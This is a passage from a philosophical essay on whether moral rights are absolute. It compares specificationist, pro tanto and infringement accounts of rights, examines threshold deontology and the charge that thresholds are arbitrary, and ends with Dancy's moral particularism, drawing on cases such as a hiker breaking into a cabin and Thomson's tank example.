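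Shafer-Landau accepts most of this but denies that it matters. A right can exist even if nobody knows its full content, and we can still know most of it. For example, we can be sure that the owner's right doesn't exclude a hiker who will otherwise freeze to death, but unsure whether it excludes one who will otherwise lose a toe.

The other two accounts also leave us unsure about the hiker's toe. Someone who thinks the owner's right is pro tanto can state it briefly but can't list everything that would outweigh it. Shafer-Landau points out that nobody has found a satisfactory procedure for weighing pro tanto rights against one another. A fixed ranking would be too rigid, and always choosing whatever does the most good would make the rights irrelevant.

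The specificationist still has a practical problem, because people need rights they can remember and teach. Brink contrasts "large print" rights, such as freedom of speech, with "fine print" rights that include all their qualifications. A fine-print right to free speech might need clauses on incitement, libel, harassment at work, and the time and place of a demonstration. Few people could recite it, and the list would still be incomplete. The fine-print right could still be real, but a protester who demands free speech is invoking the large-print right, which specificationists have to say does not, strictly speaking, exist.

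### Can a right explain a verdict that we used to define it?

Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, raised a deeper objection. She imagined a man, Aggressor, driving a tank at another man, Victim, who can't escape but has an anti-tank gun. Most people think Victim may use it, even though Aggressor seems to have a right not to be killed, and Thomson wanted to know why.

One answer is that people have only a right not to be killed wrongly. Thomson once accepted this view but came to think that it explains nothing. It amounts to saying that Victim doesn't act wrongly because he doesn't act wrongly.

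A more informative answer describes the exception without using moral words. Perhaps people have a right not to be killed unless they are trying to kill someone who has every reason to think he can survive only by killing them. This covers Aggressor, but Thomson thought it was also permissible to kill the child strapped to the tank, the lone workman on the side track in the runaway trolley case, and a second driver who is hallucinating and believes he is protecting his family. Each case needs another exception, and we seem to find the exceptions only by first deciding which killings are permissible. If so, we can't explain why a killing is permissible by saying that the victim's right didn't cover it.

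Shafer-Landau replies that the exceptions may be few and general. Suppose people have a right not to be killed except when they are an immediate threat to somebody's life. Anyone who knows this and sees a man taking aim with a loaded pistol can work out that killing him would not infringe his right. The content of the right explains why, as a general principle should. A difficult case may force us to revise the exceptions, but every moral theory has to revise its principles when they conflict with judgments we are unwilling to give up.

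He also argues that Thomson's objection applies equally to her own account. We have to consider everything that bears on the case to find out whether a right has an exception, and also to find out whether it is outweighed or justifiably infringed. If this prevents a specified right from explaining anything, it should also prevent a right that can be outweighed or infringed from doing so.

Thomson noticed that if Victim may kill Aggressor because Aggressor's right is overridden, and "overridden" means only that Victim may infringe it, the explanation is as empty as before. Victim might have a more stringent right that overrides Aggressor's, but it can't simply be the right to preserve his life, because a starving man may not kill and eat you. It can't be the right to preserve his life against an attack either, because someone facing a gunman may not use a bystander as a shield. We could credit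 Victim with a special right to kill people who are about to kill him, but we would have invented it to fit the case. Thomson's objection about circularity therefore doesn't favor either side, and she ended her lecture by saying that philosophers still need an account of what appeals to rights contribute to moral arguments.

The next part of the tank story favours specificationism. Suppose the tank stalls before Victim fires, and Aggressor climbs out, falls and breaks both ankles. Victim may no longer kill him, even to save five patients with Aggressor's organs. If Aggressor forfeited his right by attacking, it is hard to see how breaking his ankles restored it, especially if he is still plotting against Victim on his way to jail. A specificationist can say that Aggressor always had the same right not to be killed except while he threatens someone's life. The exception applied while he was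 driving at Victim and stopped applying when the tank stalled.

The workman on the side track is a harder case, because he has done nothing wrong and it seems unfair that his protection should depend on how many people are on the other track. Shafer-Landau replies that all six workmen have the same right, with the same exceptions, and that the man on the side track has the bad luck to be where an exception applies. Many people will find this reply cold, but anyone who thinks the driver may turn the trolley already accepts that an innocent man can lose his life through bad luck, whatever they say about his right.

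### Rights as premises and rights as conclusions

Brink thinks that much of this dispute comes from using the word "right" for two things. A contributory right is an input to a moral debate, and other considerations can outweigh it. A resultant right is the entitlement someone has once we have weighed everything correctly. The owner has a contributory right that strangers stay out of her cabin, but her resultant right is narrower and doesn't exclude the hiker.

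Only contributory rights can serve as premises. Suppose a stranger wants to use the cabin for a party, and the owner says he can't because it is her property. This gives him a reason he can recognise before they settle whether he may use it. If she appealed to her resultant right instead, she would only be repeating her conclusion that he may not come in. Brink regards contributory rights as more basic because we arrive at resultant rights by weighing contributory ones.

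American constitutional law treats rights in this way. When a law restricts a fundamental right, judges usually apply a test called strict scrutiny, which the law passes only if it serves a compelling public interest and restricts the right as little as possible. The test is demanding, but Brink cites a study of federal cases in which 30 per cent of the laws passed it. The judges who upheld these laws could accept that people had the constitutional right and still find that the government had a good enough reason to restrict it.

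Brink argues that we need both kinds of right, and that absolutism is plausible only for resultant rights. A resultant right can't be outweighed, because a claim that is outweighed doesn't count as one. This makes Shafer-Landau's conclusion that every right is absolute much less surprising, since he reserves the word "right" for what remains after the weighing.

### Why does the hiker owe the owner anything?

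When the storm ends, the hiker should surely pay for the window, the food and the furniture. Feinberg thought this showed that he had infringed the owner's right. If he hadn't, she might deserve his sympathy or charity, but he wouldn't owe her compensation as a debt. Thomson made the same argument about someone who breaks into a freezer and takes a steak to save a child with a protein deficiency. According to Shafer-Landau, Phillip Montague objected that unless the owner has some right, we also can't explain why the person who took the steak should feel regret, apologise or even explain himself.

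Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, added that we can have duties to a right-holder even before we act against the right. Suppose a manufacturer promises 100 widgets to each of two companies by Friday, but a supplier's failure leaves him able to make only 100 in all. One company would lose $1,000 without its widgets, and the other $800. He should tell both companies and try to buy a release from one. He may not simply decide which contract matters more and ignore the other company. If there is no time to seek a release, he should compensate whichever company goes without. If that company never had a right to its widgets, he would have nothing to be released from. Similarly, if the hiker could phone the cabin's owner from the doorstep, he ought to ask her before breaking the window, even though he may go in whatever she says.

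In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a Minnesota court considered a similar case. A shipowner had kept his ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court found that he had acted prudently but still had to pay, because he had used someone else's property to save his own. This supports the judgment that the hiker should pay. But a specificationist can accept the court's reason, which concerns who should bear the cost of saving the ship, without accepting that the shipowner infringed a right by staying.

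Shafer-Landau agrees that the hiker very likely owes compensation, but denies that this shows he infringed a right. People can owe payment without infringing a right, as a driver does when he fills up at a petrol station. On the infringement account, they can also infringe a right without owing compensation, since someone who runs across your lawn to save a drowning child infringes your right but owes you nothing. Shafer-Landau suggests that the hiker may have to pay for another reason, such as the bad effects of letting people take things without paying.

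Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, defends Thomson by arguing that the petrol station example is irrelevant. On Soriano's reading, Thomson claims only that whoever infringes a right owes compensation, and a case in which someone pays without infringing a right can't refute that. But Feinberg and Thomson infer from someone's owing compensation that he has infringed a right, so Shafer-Landau's example is relevant. The claim that Soriano attributes to Thomson would also be false, because the person who runs across your lawn infringes your right but owes you nothing.

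The petrol station is still a weak example, because the driver agreed to the price by filling up, whereas the hiker never agreed to anything with the owner. The lawn is not much better, because nobody damaged it. Thomson accepts that a father who takes a short cut across a neighbour's meadow to get his sick child to hospital may owe the neighbour nothing. But if he has to drive over plants that the neighbour depends on for a living, he should pay for at least some of the damage.

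So perhaps people owe compensation when they infringe a right and also cause a loss. Shafer-Landau could answer that if the loss matters, specificationists can appeal to it too. But a loss isn't enough by itself. The hiker owes the cabin's owner compensation if he burns $1,000 worth of her furniture, but someone who opens a better cabin nearby owes her nothing if she loses $1,000 in rent as a result. The obvious difference is that the furniture was hers and she had no right to the rent.

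The best reply for a specificationist is to include payment in the right. The owner could have a right that nobody use her cabin except in an emergency, and a further right that anyone who uses it in an emergency pay for what he damages or consumes. The hiker then infringes no right by going in, but he would violate one if he left without paying. Thomson discussed a similar proposal about promises, on which someone who receives a promise has a right that the other person either keep it or pay compensation. She objected that this makes it too easy for people to buy their way out of promises they should normally just keep. The owner's rights avoid this objection because only people in an emergency may pay instead of staying out. Thomson saw that someone might combine exceptions with payment in this way, but pointed out that treating rights as absolute was supposed to make the theory simpler.

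We can't always tell who should pay just by knowing whose right gave way. Thomson thought that if the sick child were someone else's, the neighbour might reasonably share the cost of the damaged plants with the rescuer. The neighbour's right and the damage would be the same in both cases. So Shafer-Landau is correct that compensation depends on more than infringement, but he hasn't shown that we can do without the owner's right altogether.

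### What remains after a right loses

Compensation is one part of what philosophers call moral residue, the demands and feelings that remain after someone justifiably acts against a right. Some philosophers think guilt is another part. Thomson thought that the promisor in a case like the widgets should feel guilty only if he was at fault, for example because he never asked to be released from the promise or refused to pay compensation. Someone who does his best and still causes a loss that he can't make good may deeply regret it, but he has nothing to feel guilty about. If the broken promise turns out to do no harm, he should simply be relieved.

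Shafer-Landau argues that specificationists can explain this residue as well as anyone. Even when the hiker has a good reason to go in, the owner's interest in her cabin still counts against breaking the window. That interest doesn't give her a right that he stay out, but it can explain why he should regret the damage. Brink finds no account of this kind satisfactory. He thinks the hiker owes the owner an explanation and an apology because the hiker has breached something she was entitled to, namely her contributory right.

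Kiesewetter strengthens Brink's side of the argument by looking at the kind of reason that remains when a right gives way. Suppose that Alan promises to help Belma move house. Her neighbour Daria has promised nothing, but can see that Belma could do with help. Both have a reason to help, but only Alan owes it to Belma, and only he should apologise or offer to help another day if he doesn't come. Belma can also release him from his promise. Daria may weigh the move against an evening at the theatre, but Alan may not, even if the evening includes a second play. Kiesewetter thinks these features are typical of rights.

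Suppose Alan's child falls ill, and he has to stay at home. He is justified in breaking his promise, but his reason for keeping it is still different from Daria's. He should still tell Belma that he is sorry. If he could reach her, she could still release him, so there must be something left to release him from. The promise can also still affect what he should do. In another version, Alan may break his promise because an old friend is in town for just one day. If he learns that an equally close friend will be helping Belma, he should go to Belma's after all, because seeing that friend and keeping the promise together outweigh seeing the first friend. The promise must still count, since it makes the difference here. Kiesewetter concludes that Belma still has a right to Alan's help, even when he may stay away.

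A specificationist could reply that Belma still has a claim but not a right, because only undefeated claims are rights. Kiesewetter answers that this only renames pro tanto rights. He seems correct, at least about specificationists who accept that the promise is still owed to Belma. Shafer-Landau says that considerations left out of a specified right work exactly as overridden pro tanto rights do. If so, he and Kiesewetter agree about what Alan has reason to do and disagree mainly about whether to call Belma's claim a right.

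Kiesewetter's account also makes the pro tanto and infringement accounts harder to distinguish. He uses "pro tanto right" to mean a full right, with a directed duty, and he counts Thomson and Feinberg as allies.

### Which exceptions belong to the right?

Some views build only some exceptions into a right. *The Moral Specification of Rights* (Liberto 2014) proposes that an exception belongs to a right only if it has the same justification as rights themselves have in the moral theory we accept. Suppose the point of rights is to protect people's basic needs. An exception that lets the hiker survive would serve the same purpose, so it would be part of the cabin owner's right, and the hiker would not infringe it. If the government seized her cabin to boost the local economy, and the seizure was justified for a reason unrelated to basic needs, it would still infringe her right.

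A stricter kind of specificationism allows only other rights to limit a right. We work out what rights everyone can hold at the same time, rather than weighing the owner's right against the good that the hiker could do by breaking in. If the hiker has a right to use what he needs to stay alive, the owner can't also have a right to shut him out. But he doesn't need to have her furniture for free, so she can still have a right to be paid for it. This explains why he owes her compensation. It also answers Thomson's charge of circularity, because we can know what the rights are without first knowing whether the break-in is permissible.

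But it may make the exceptions too narrow. Suppose the hiker is safe in his own tent, and a stray dog is freezing to death outside the cabin. Many people would think he may break a window to save the dog and should pay for it afterwards. If animals have no rights, no one else's right limits the owner's, so the hiker would have to let the dog die. Someone who holds this view must accept that result, say that the dog has a right, or find a human right that breaking the window would protect.

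### What the disagreement means for absolute rights

Someone who denies that any right is absolute and someone who says that every right is absolute can agree about which break-ins and killings are permissible. The first says that the owner has a right which the hiker may infringe, and the second says that she has a narrower right which he may not infringe. Both can hold that he may break in and that he owes her compensation. Shafer-Landau stresses that specificationism doesn't tell us which exceptions there are. We therefore can't choose between the three accounts by asking which protects people best, since each can describe the same protection in different words.

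Kiesewetter thinks the choice still matters to moral theory. Suppose someone has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Many people think he must save the five. This is hard to justify for philosophers who refuse to add up the benefits to different people, and Kiesewetter offers them a justification that starts from each patient's pro tanto right to be saved. A specificationist could reach the same verdict by saying that nobody has a right to be saved at the expense of a larger group. Kiesewetter could say that the patient who needed the whole supply had a right that was overridden, whereas the specificationist would have to say that he had no right to the drug in that situation.

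Even opponents of specificationism can accept some absolute rights if they are described narrowly enough. Thomson said her view was consistent with both an absolute right not to be killed wrongly and a non-absolute right not to be killed. Feinberg gave a less trivial example, the right of a normal adult not to be shot in the back of the head by someone who wants to spend his money on luxuries. He thought everyone who believes in a right to life would agree that this narrower right holds in all circumstances.

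Feinberg also pointed out that calling a right "absolute" can mean that its holder always has it, even when someone may justifiably infringe it. In this sense, which is weaker than Gewirth's, the right of the child tied to the tank could be absolute even if blowing up the tank is permissible.

The woman who believes that murder is always wrong and that every right has limits should therefore say how she is describing rights. If she means that familiar rights such as life, property and free speech have exceptions when we state them briefly, Shafer-Landau agrees, but he would add that these statements are abbreviations and the full versions are absolute. The argument that she contradicts herself rests on the premise that no right is absolute, which a specificationist would reject.

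But specificationism doesn't give Abrams's mother the kind of absolute right Gewirth was looking for, because it lets the description of a right mention disasters. Suppose it would be permissible for Abrams to torture her to save the city. A specificationist could say she has an absolute right not to be tortured except to save a city, while Gewirth would say her right not to be tortured is not absolute. They would be describing the same morality, and neither description would help Abrams decide whether saving the city is an exception.

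## Strong rules with a breaking point

Many people who deny that any right is absolute still think that some rights are very strong. They would not let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, but they might let someone kill one innocent person to save a million. If they are right, the rule against killing has a breaking point. Critics doubt that anyone can give a reason for setting that point at one number of lives rather than another.

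### Ross on competing duties

For Ross, a prima facie duty always counts, but what you ought to do depends on all the duties that apply. He listed keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, giving people what they deserve, helping others, improving oneself and not harming anyone. He had no formula for combining these duties, and compared the final judgment to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody can calculate from its particular beauties and defects.

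Ross's view and utilitarianism both allow people to break a promise when enough is at stake, but they differ on how much is enough. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, and all the other effects are equal. A utilitarian, who thinks we should always produce the most good, has to say that the promise-maker should break it. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking the promise.

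Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, because a kept promise strengthens people's trust in one another and a broken one weakens it. If these effects are worth x and y units, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x units and breaking it produces 1,001 − y, so keeping it probably produces more good. Ross answered that we can raise the benefit to B. If it is 1,000 + x + y + z, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + x + z units after the loss of trust, which is z more than keeping it. The utilitarian must then recommend breaking the promise, however small z is. Ross also imagined a promise between two men dying alone together. Nobody else's trust is at stake, but Ross thought the promise would still bind.

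The same reasoning applies to killing. Ross considered the duty not to harm people more binding than the duty to help them, and said that we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. He didn't give the duty a numerical weight, but if it weighed as much as saving 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to kill one person to save two and permissible to kill one to save a million. The second judgment doesn't undermine the first.

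### Nozick's footnote and Moore's threshold

Nozick called rights "side constraints", or limits on how people may pursue their goals. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he raised the possibility that people may breach these constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Brink thinks Nozick mentioned this possibility without endorsing it, while Rumbold (2018), in *Towards a More Particularist View of Rights’ Stringency*, thinks he recognised that something could justify infringing a right. Nozick later wrote, in a remark that Ellis (1992) quotes in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, that he had not imagined the transition as a smooth one. This gives Rumbold some support, because it suggests that Nozick did imagine a transition.

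The footnote matters because much of Nozick's case against taxation depends on the strength of property rights. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding illicitly between "to some extent" and "entirely". Showing that a right constrains what others may do does not show that nothing could outweigh it.

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a breaking point in a 1989 article on torture, calling himself a threshold deontologist. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore thinks that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others. But he thinks it becomes permissible, and perhaps a duty, when enough people are in danger. His case is strongest when the act would prevent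 something horrible, rather than make people who are already comfortable better off.

Moore and Alexander disagree about thresholds, but they co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, which presents thresholds as a way to avoid a charge of fanaticism. An absolutist has to say that torturing one innocent person would be wrong even if a hidden nuclear device would otherwise kill a million. Moore can deny this without accepting that it is permissible to torture one person to save two.

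Moore's view is close to Ross's, but his threshold is usually so high that he and an absolutist would almost always agree in practice. Moore and Ross may also differ about what happens below the threshold. On Ross's model, the lives that a killing would save always count in its favour, but they don't outweigh the duty not to kill until there are enough of them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggested that some reasons work by excluding others. Rumbold illustrates this with someone who has promised to plan the weekend according to their own wishes and not their partner's. The partner's wishes then play no part in the decision, however strong they are. If the rule against killing works like this, the benefits of killing someone don't count at all until they reach the threshold.

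Someone who believes that every right has limits can accept a threshold for any right. But if she defines "murder" as the intentional killing of an innocent person, she can't accept a threshold for the rule against murder and also believe that murder is always wrong.

### One life short of a thousand

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, imagines that a man named Janik discovers a bomb. He can stop it only by reaching a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, and removing the detonator will kill her. If the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives, whether Janik may kill her depends on how many people the bomb threatens.

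| People Janik would save | Someone who maximises good outcomes | Someone with a threshold of 1,000 | An absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | He should kill her | He must not kill her | He must not kill her |
| 999 | He should kill her | He must not kill her | He must not kill her |
| 1,000 | He should kill her | He may kill her | He must not kill her |
| 1,000,000 | He should kill her | He may kill her | He must not kill her |

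The threshold gives plausible answers in the top and bottom rows, but not in the middle ones. Brink calls it perverse that going from 2 lives to 999 makes no difference to what Janik may do, while going from 999 to 1,000 decides whether the bystander lives.

Alexander noticed the stranger result that Janik can make it permissible to kill the bystander by endangering one more person. Suppose that 999 people are in danger, which is too few for Janik to be allowed to kill the bystander. If Janik persuades a passer-by to walk into the building with the bomb, 1,000 people are in danger, and he may kill the bystander to save them all. This does nothing for the passer-by, who was safe to begin with, but it allows Janik to save the other 999.

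Moore could reply that people whom Janik has deliberately put in danger don't count towards the threshold. That rules out the trick, but suppose the passer-by wanders in by accident while looking for a toilet. The bystander will then die because of that accident. Someone who accepts a precise threshold has to accept this result.

It is also unclear how people should reason once the number of lives at stake passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and a bomb threatens 1,510 people. Janik can save 1,500 of them by killing one bystander, and the other ten by killing a second. If he should simply produce the best outcome above the threshold, he should kill both. But if only the ten had been in danger, killing the second bystander would have been wrong. Moore would do better to require a separate justification for each killing. Killing the second bystander would then be wrong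 in both cases, because it would save only ten people.

### Why a thousand?

Critics ask why the threshold should be 1,000 rather than 900 or 2,000. Nagel once illustrated such a threshold with the deaths of fifty innocent people. Alexander thinks thresholds are arbitrary and that deontologists add them only to avoid embarrassing examples.

Ellis developed the charge of arbitrariness in detail. He imagined terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone, and a series of cases in which the number of hostages rises from 1 to 400. A deontologist who isn't an absolutist might say that the murder is wrong when it would save one hostage but permissible when it would save 400. According to Ellis, she then seems committed to four claims that can't all be true:

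1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the boundary between right and wrong.
4. The boundary between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

The deontologist might deny claim 2 by saying that a wise person can judge where the number lies. Ellis called this little more than bluff, because judgment needs something to go on. He compared her with a driver who breaks the speed limit on an empty road to take a heart attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about whether the driver was justified, but they know what is relevant, because the speed limit and the decision to break it were both meant to protect life and limb. But a deontologist thinks that murder is wrong in itself, whatever its effects, and Ellis couldn't see how she could weigh that wrongness against a number of deaths.

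She might instead say that the murder is always wrong, but that at some point a person has to do it. This resembles Nagel's idea of a moral blind alley, in which every option is wrong. Ellis replied that this leaves her with a similar problem, because she now has to say how many hostages it takes before a person has to do something wrong.

Ellis is right that no further fact about 27 hostages could show that 27 is the correct number. But his argument seems to prove too much. Ross also thought that a promise binds for reasons unrelated to its effects, yet we can tell that preventing a serious accident matters more than keeping a trivial appointment. We couldn't know this if it were impossible to compare such a duty with a benefit. We may be able to recognise clear cases at both ends without a formula for the cases between them.

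Absolutists also have to draw lines. *The Rights Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell 2023) says that only absolutists and utilitarians avoid arbitrariness, but a footnote in Ellis's article suggests otherwise. An absolutist who forbids murder usually allows people to kill an attacker in self-defence, but not to kill a man to stop him treading on their gouty foot. Many threats fall between these two cases, and the absolutist has to say how serious a threat must be before killing the person who poses it is no longer murder. She may find this threshold as hard to justify as Moore finds his.

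### A vague boundary or a sliding one

Brink thinks moderate deontologists can do without a precise threshold. If we add grains of sand one at a time, we eventually have a heap, but there need not be a particular grain that turns the sand into one. Similarly, there may be no particular number of lives at which killing an innocent person becomes permissible. It is clearly wrong to kill one person to save two and clearly permissible to kill one to save a million, but for some numbers in between there may be no definite answer.

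This helps with the passer-by, because one more person in the building would no longer change a killing from clearly wrong to clearly permissible. It doesn't explain why the unclear cases lie where they do. Ellis had already considered a reply like Brink's, and objected that a vague boundary between 50 and 60 hostages is just as arbitrary as a precise one at 57. The boundary between red and orange is vague too, but people's agreement about clear cases of red and orange settles roughly where it falls. Agreement can't settle a moral question this way, because a whole society can be wrong about whom it may kill.

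Another proposal makes the threshold depend on how bad the act is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a sliding scale, and points out that it should take much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. For example, saving one life might be enough to justify breaking a stranger's arm, while killing a stranger might require saving 1,000 lives, and killing two might require saving 2,000. This is more plausible than a single threshold for every wrong, and it explains why thresholds differ, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't all be twice as high.

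A sliding scale may also turn deontology into a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. Someone who follows the scale for killing acts as if she were minimizing deaths, with each killing she commits counting as 1,000. She would still act differently from an ordinary consequentialist. Suppose five gangsters are each about to murder someone, and she can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. An ordinary consequentialist would tell her to do it, because one murder is better than five. On the sliding scale, she must refuse, because her own murder counts as 1,000 deaths and the gangsters' murders count as five.

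*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) answers Alexander by treating the threshold as part of deontology itself. Deontologists already need a way to resolve conflicts between obligations, and one way is to let the most stringent obligation prevail. If the obligation to save people becomes more stringent as their number grows, it may eventually override the obligation not to kill. The threshold is the point where this happens, so deontologists don't have to add it to handle awkward cases. But Ellis would still ask why this happens at 1,000 lives.

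### Can the purpose of a rule settle where it breaks?

Ellis thought the law could provide a better model. Legislators can use a law's purpose to decide roughly where a limit should go. Within that range they have to pick a point arbitrarily, and people accept this. A speed limit of 48 or 52 miles an hour would serve as well as one of 50, but a limit of 5 or 200 would not. He suggested that we think of moral requirements as a kind of unenforced law, with the same purposes as the law.

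This makes the arbitrariness harmless, but it would be a major concession for Moore, who would have to give up the belief that murder is wrong in itself and say that its wrongness depends on what a rule against murder is for.

*A Contractualist Approach to Threshold Deontology* (2026) starts from the fact that people expect governments to follow their own rules, but often support changing those rules after an extreme rise in prices so that the state can collect more tax. It uses a model from game theory to argue that no social contract can be stable unless it allows for deviations in extreme circumstances. For example, if two parties renew an agreement every year, each keeps to it as long as the future benefits of cooperating are greater than what it could gain by breaking the agreement now. In an extraordinary year, the gain from breaking it may be greater. If the agreement already allows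 for such years, a party can depart from its usual terms without ending it.

This gives a reason to have a breaking point and suggests putting it where people would otherwise abandon the agreement. It fits taxes on an energy company better than Janik's bystander. The company loses some of its profits but still benefits from a stable society, whereas the bystander dies. She might have agreed in advance to a rule that made everyone safer, but stability alone doesn't show that it is right to kill her.

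### Where do the exceptions stop?

Some critics think that anyone who admits one exception has given up the reason for having the rule. Julian Sanchez makes this point about Nozick. An absolute constraint may require letting millions of people die, but it makes sense if morality is about how you treat each individual rather than what happens in the world. If you allow an exception because too many people would die, you are relying on the kind of reasoning that the constraint was supposed to exclude. MacAskill and colleagues raise the same objection with a surgeon who could use one patient's body to grow organs for a million people. If sacrificing him for five people is wrong because he is not a mere resource for others, the same reason applies when the sacrifice would save a million.

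Johnson replies that respect for persons also concerns the people we fail to save. Janik has to respect the bystander, but he also has to take account of everyone who will die if he does nothing. The same value can therefore explain both why he normally may not kill her and why he sometimes may. This is a good answer to Sanchez, but Johnson still has to explain why respect for two people in danger isn't enough to permit killing her.

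Alexander also objected that once the threshold is reached, threshold deontologists treat the person they sacrifice as an expendable resource. Johnson disagrees because she thinks the constraint still applies even when someone is justified in infringing it. She compares Janik, who kills one person to save 10,001, with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to charity. Each act leaves 10,000 more people alive. We would admire Claudia for acting gladly and without hesitation, but we would worry about Janik if he felt the same. He should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, which combines something like guilt with the knowledge that he had to act as he did.

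Johnson is probably right about how Janik should feel, but that doesn't settle the dispute. A utilitarian can also want people to feel terrible about killing, because those who kill without remorse are dangerous. Janik's remorse may also do little to console the bystander.

A related fear is that anyone who accepts an exception for catastrophes will have to accept many others. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if the death penalty deters enough murders, the state may have a moral duty to use it. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that threshold deontology doesn't imply such a duty, even if executions deter murder. It argues that an execution is a deliberate killing by the state and an unjustified punishment, so it is not equivalent to a murder that the state fails to prevent.

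A threshold can resist this kind of argument if it applies to each person killed. Suppose that each execution prevents five murders. A government might claim that executing 200 people would reach the threshold because it would save 1,000 lives. But each execution would still save only five, and repeating that small benefit can't turn it into the prevention of a catastrophe. Officials could still get around the threshold by exaggerating the danger, but they can also evade an absolute rule, for example by denying that what they are doing is torture.

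### Pressure from below

A threshold is a compromise, and critics can also ask why the rule should hold when two or five lives are at stake. MacAskill and colleagues consider the six people in the original transplant case before any of them knows who has the healthy organs. Each has a 5/6 chance of survival if the surgeon will kill the healthy one and a 1/6 chance if she won't, so they would all want her to do it.

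One could reply that people do know who is healthy, so what they would have wanted in ignorance is irrelevant. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026) discusses a case from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk in which the ignorance is real. Three people are in separate closed suitcases. A train is about to hit two of the suitcases, and you can stop it by pushing the third off a bridge into its path. You don't know who is in which suitcase. Each person has a 1/3 chance of survival if you do nothing and a 2/3 chance if you push, so it seems that all three would want you to push. But if you opened the suitcase on the bridge and found Anna, a deontologist would tell you not to kill her to save the other two, and would say the same whoever was inside. It is odd if you may push the suitcase only as long as you don't look inside.

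Deontologists have two plausible replies, contrary to what the post's author thinks, though both are uncomfortable. They can say that you may not push, and accept that this worsens everyone's chances. Or they can say that you may push while nobody has a special complaint, but that opening the suitcase gives Anna one. Moore and an absolutist both face this problem, because only two lives are at stake and no plausible threshold is that low.

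### How weak can a right be?

The debate about thresholds concerns killing and torture, where almost everyone expects the breaking point to be high. Many philosophers, including Brink, think all rights are strong to some degree simply because they are rights. Rumbold doubts that we can assume this. He separates the claim that knowing something is a right tells us something about its strength from the more specific claim that it tells us the right defeats at least some competing considerations. He argues that the usual defences of both claims have serious problems, and that there could be rights that routinely give way, or even never defeat any opposing reason. He doesn't claim to have disproved the traditional view.

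Suppose you promise a friend that you will check on her houseplants today, and then you get a mild headache. She has a right to have you go, but perhaps it is permissible to wait until tomorrow. If so, her right has a very low breaking point. Brink could respond by reserving the word "right" for stronger claims, but that would not change how strong a reason you need to justify breaking your promise.

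If Rumbold is right, Moore can't defend a high threshold for killing just by pointing out that people have a right not to be killed. He has to appeal to what is at stake for the person who would die. Someone who says only that every right has limits hasn't said whether a particular right can be overridden to prevent a headache or only to prevent the destruction of a city.

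## Particularism: wrong acts without exceptionless rules

Ross thought that other duties can outweigh a promise, but that a promise always counts for something. Moral particularists doubt even this. The best known of them, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, sets out their case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. In the version he finds most defensible, some moral principles may be true, but moral judgment doesn't depend on having a supply of them, as generalists think it does.

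Dancy argues against both absolute and contributory moral principles. If "don't break your promises" is an absolute principle, every broken promise is wrong overall, whereas a contributory principle, like Ross's, states only a pro tanto duty to keep them.

Particularism may appeal to someone who believes that murder is always wrong and that every right has limits. They could say that each murder is wrong because of what happens in that case, without relying on an exceptionless rule or an absolute right.

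### Dancy's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another case, or may count against the act. Dancy calls this holism about reasons.
2. So general principles don't fix what reasons there are in a particular case.
3. So moral judgment doesn't need general principles.

Dancy supports the first step with examples, some from outside morality. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no reason at all to believe that it is red. Reasons for action seem to vary in the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that interferes in private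 life. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) discusses the particularists' favourite example, enjoyment. You normally have a reason to do what you would enjoy, but a bully's enjoyment of humiliating someone is no reason for him to do it, and seems to make it worse.

A man at your door says he is collecting for a children's hospital, and you promise to give him £100 on Friday. On Thursday you find out that there is no hospital. Almost everyone would agree that you needn't pay. It is more natural to say that the fraud stopped your promise from ever counting in favour of paying than that the promise counted but was outweighed by the harm of rewarding a swindler. When a promise is outweighed, you usually still owe the other person something, such as the apology Alan owes Belma, but you don't owe the swindler an apology.

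A generalist can agree and add a condition to the principle. Perhaps what always counts is having made a promise without being deceived. Dancy considers this reply for promises made under duress, and doubts that the additions would ever end. He also thinks the longer principle confuses reasons with the conditions they depend on. If the hospital exists, your reason to pay is that you promised. The fact that nobody deceived you is what Dancy calls an enabling condition, which has to hold for the promise to count but isn't itself a reason to pay.

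The distinction is a good one, but generalists can use it too. Brink holds that a promise binds only if it is free and voluntary, which he treats as an enabling condition. He also holds that every promise that meets this condition makes the same contribution. He can therefore accept everything Dancy says about the swindler and still believe in a general principle about promises.

### Can varying reasons follow a rule?

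Particularism does not follow merely from the fact that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Holton, in his half of Cullity and Holton, illustrates this with a compost heap whose worms do best at a certain level of acidity. Adding something alkaline is good for a heap that is too acid and bad for one that is already too alkaline, but a gardener could still write down a short set of principles that covers every heap. Holton concludes that particularists also need to show that there are infinitely many considerations to take into account.

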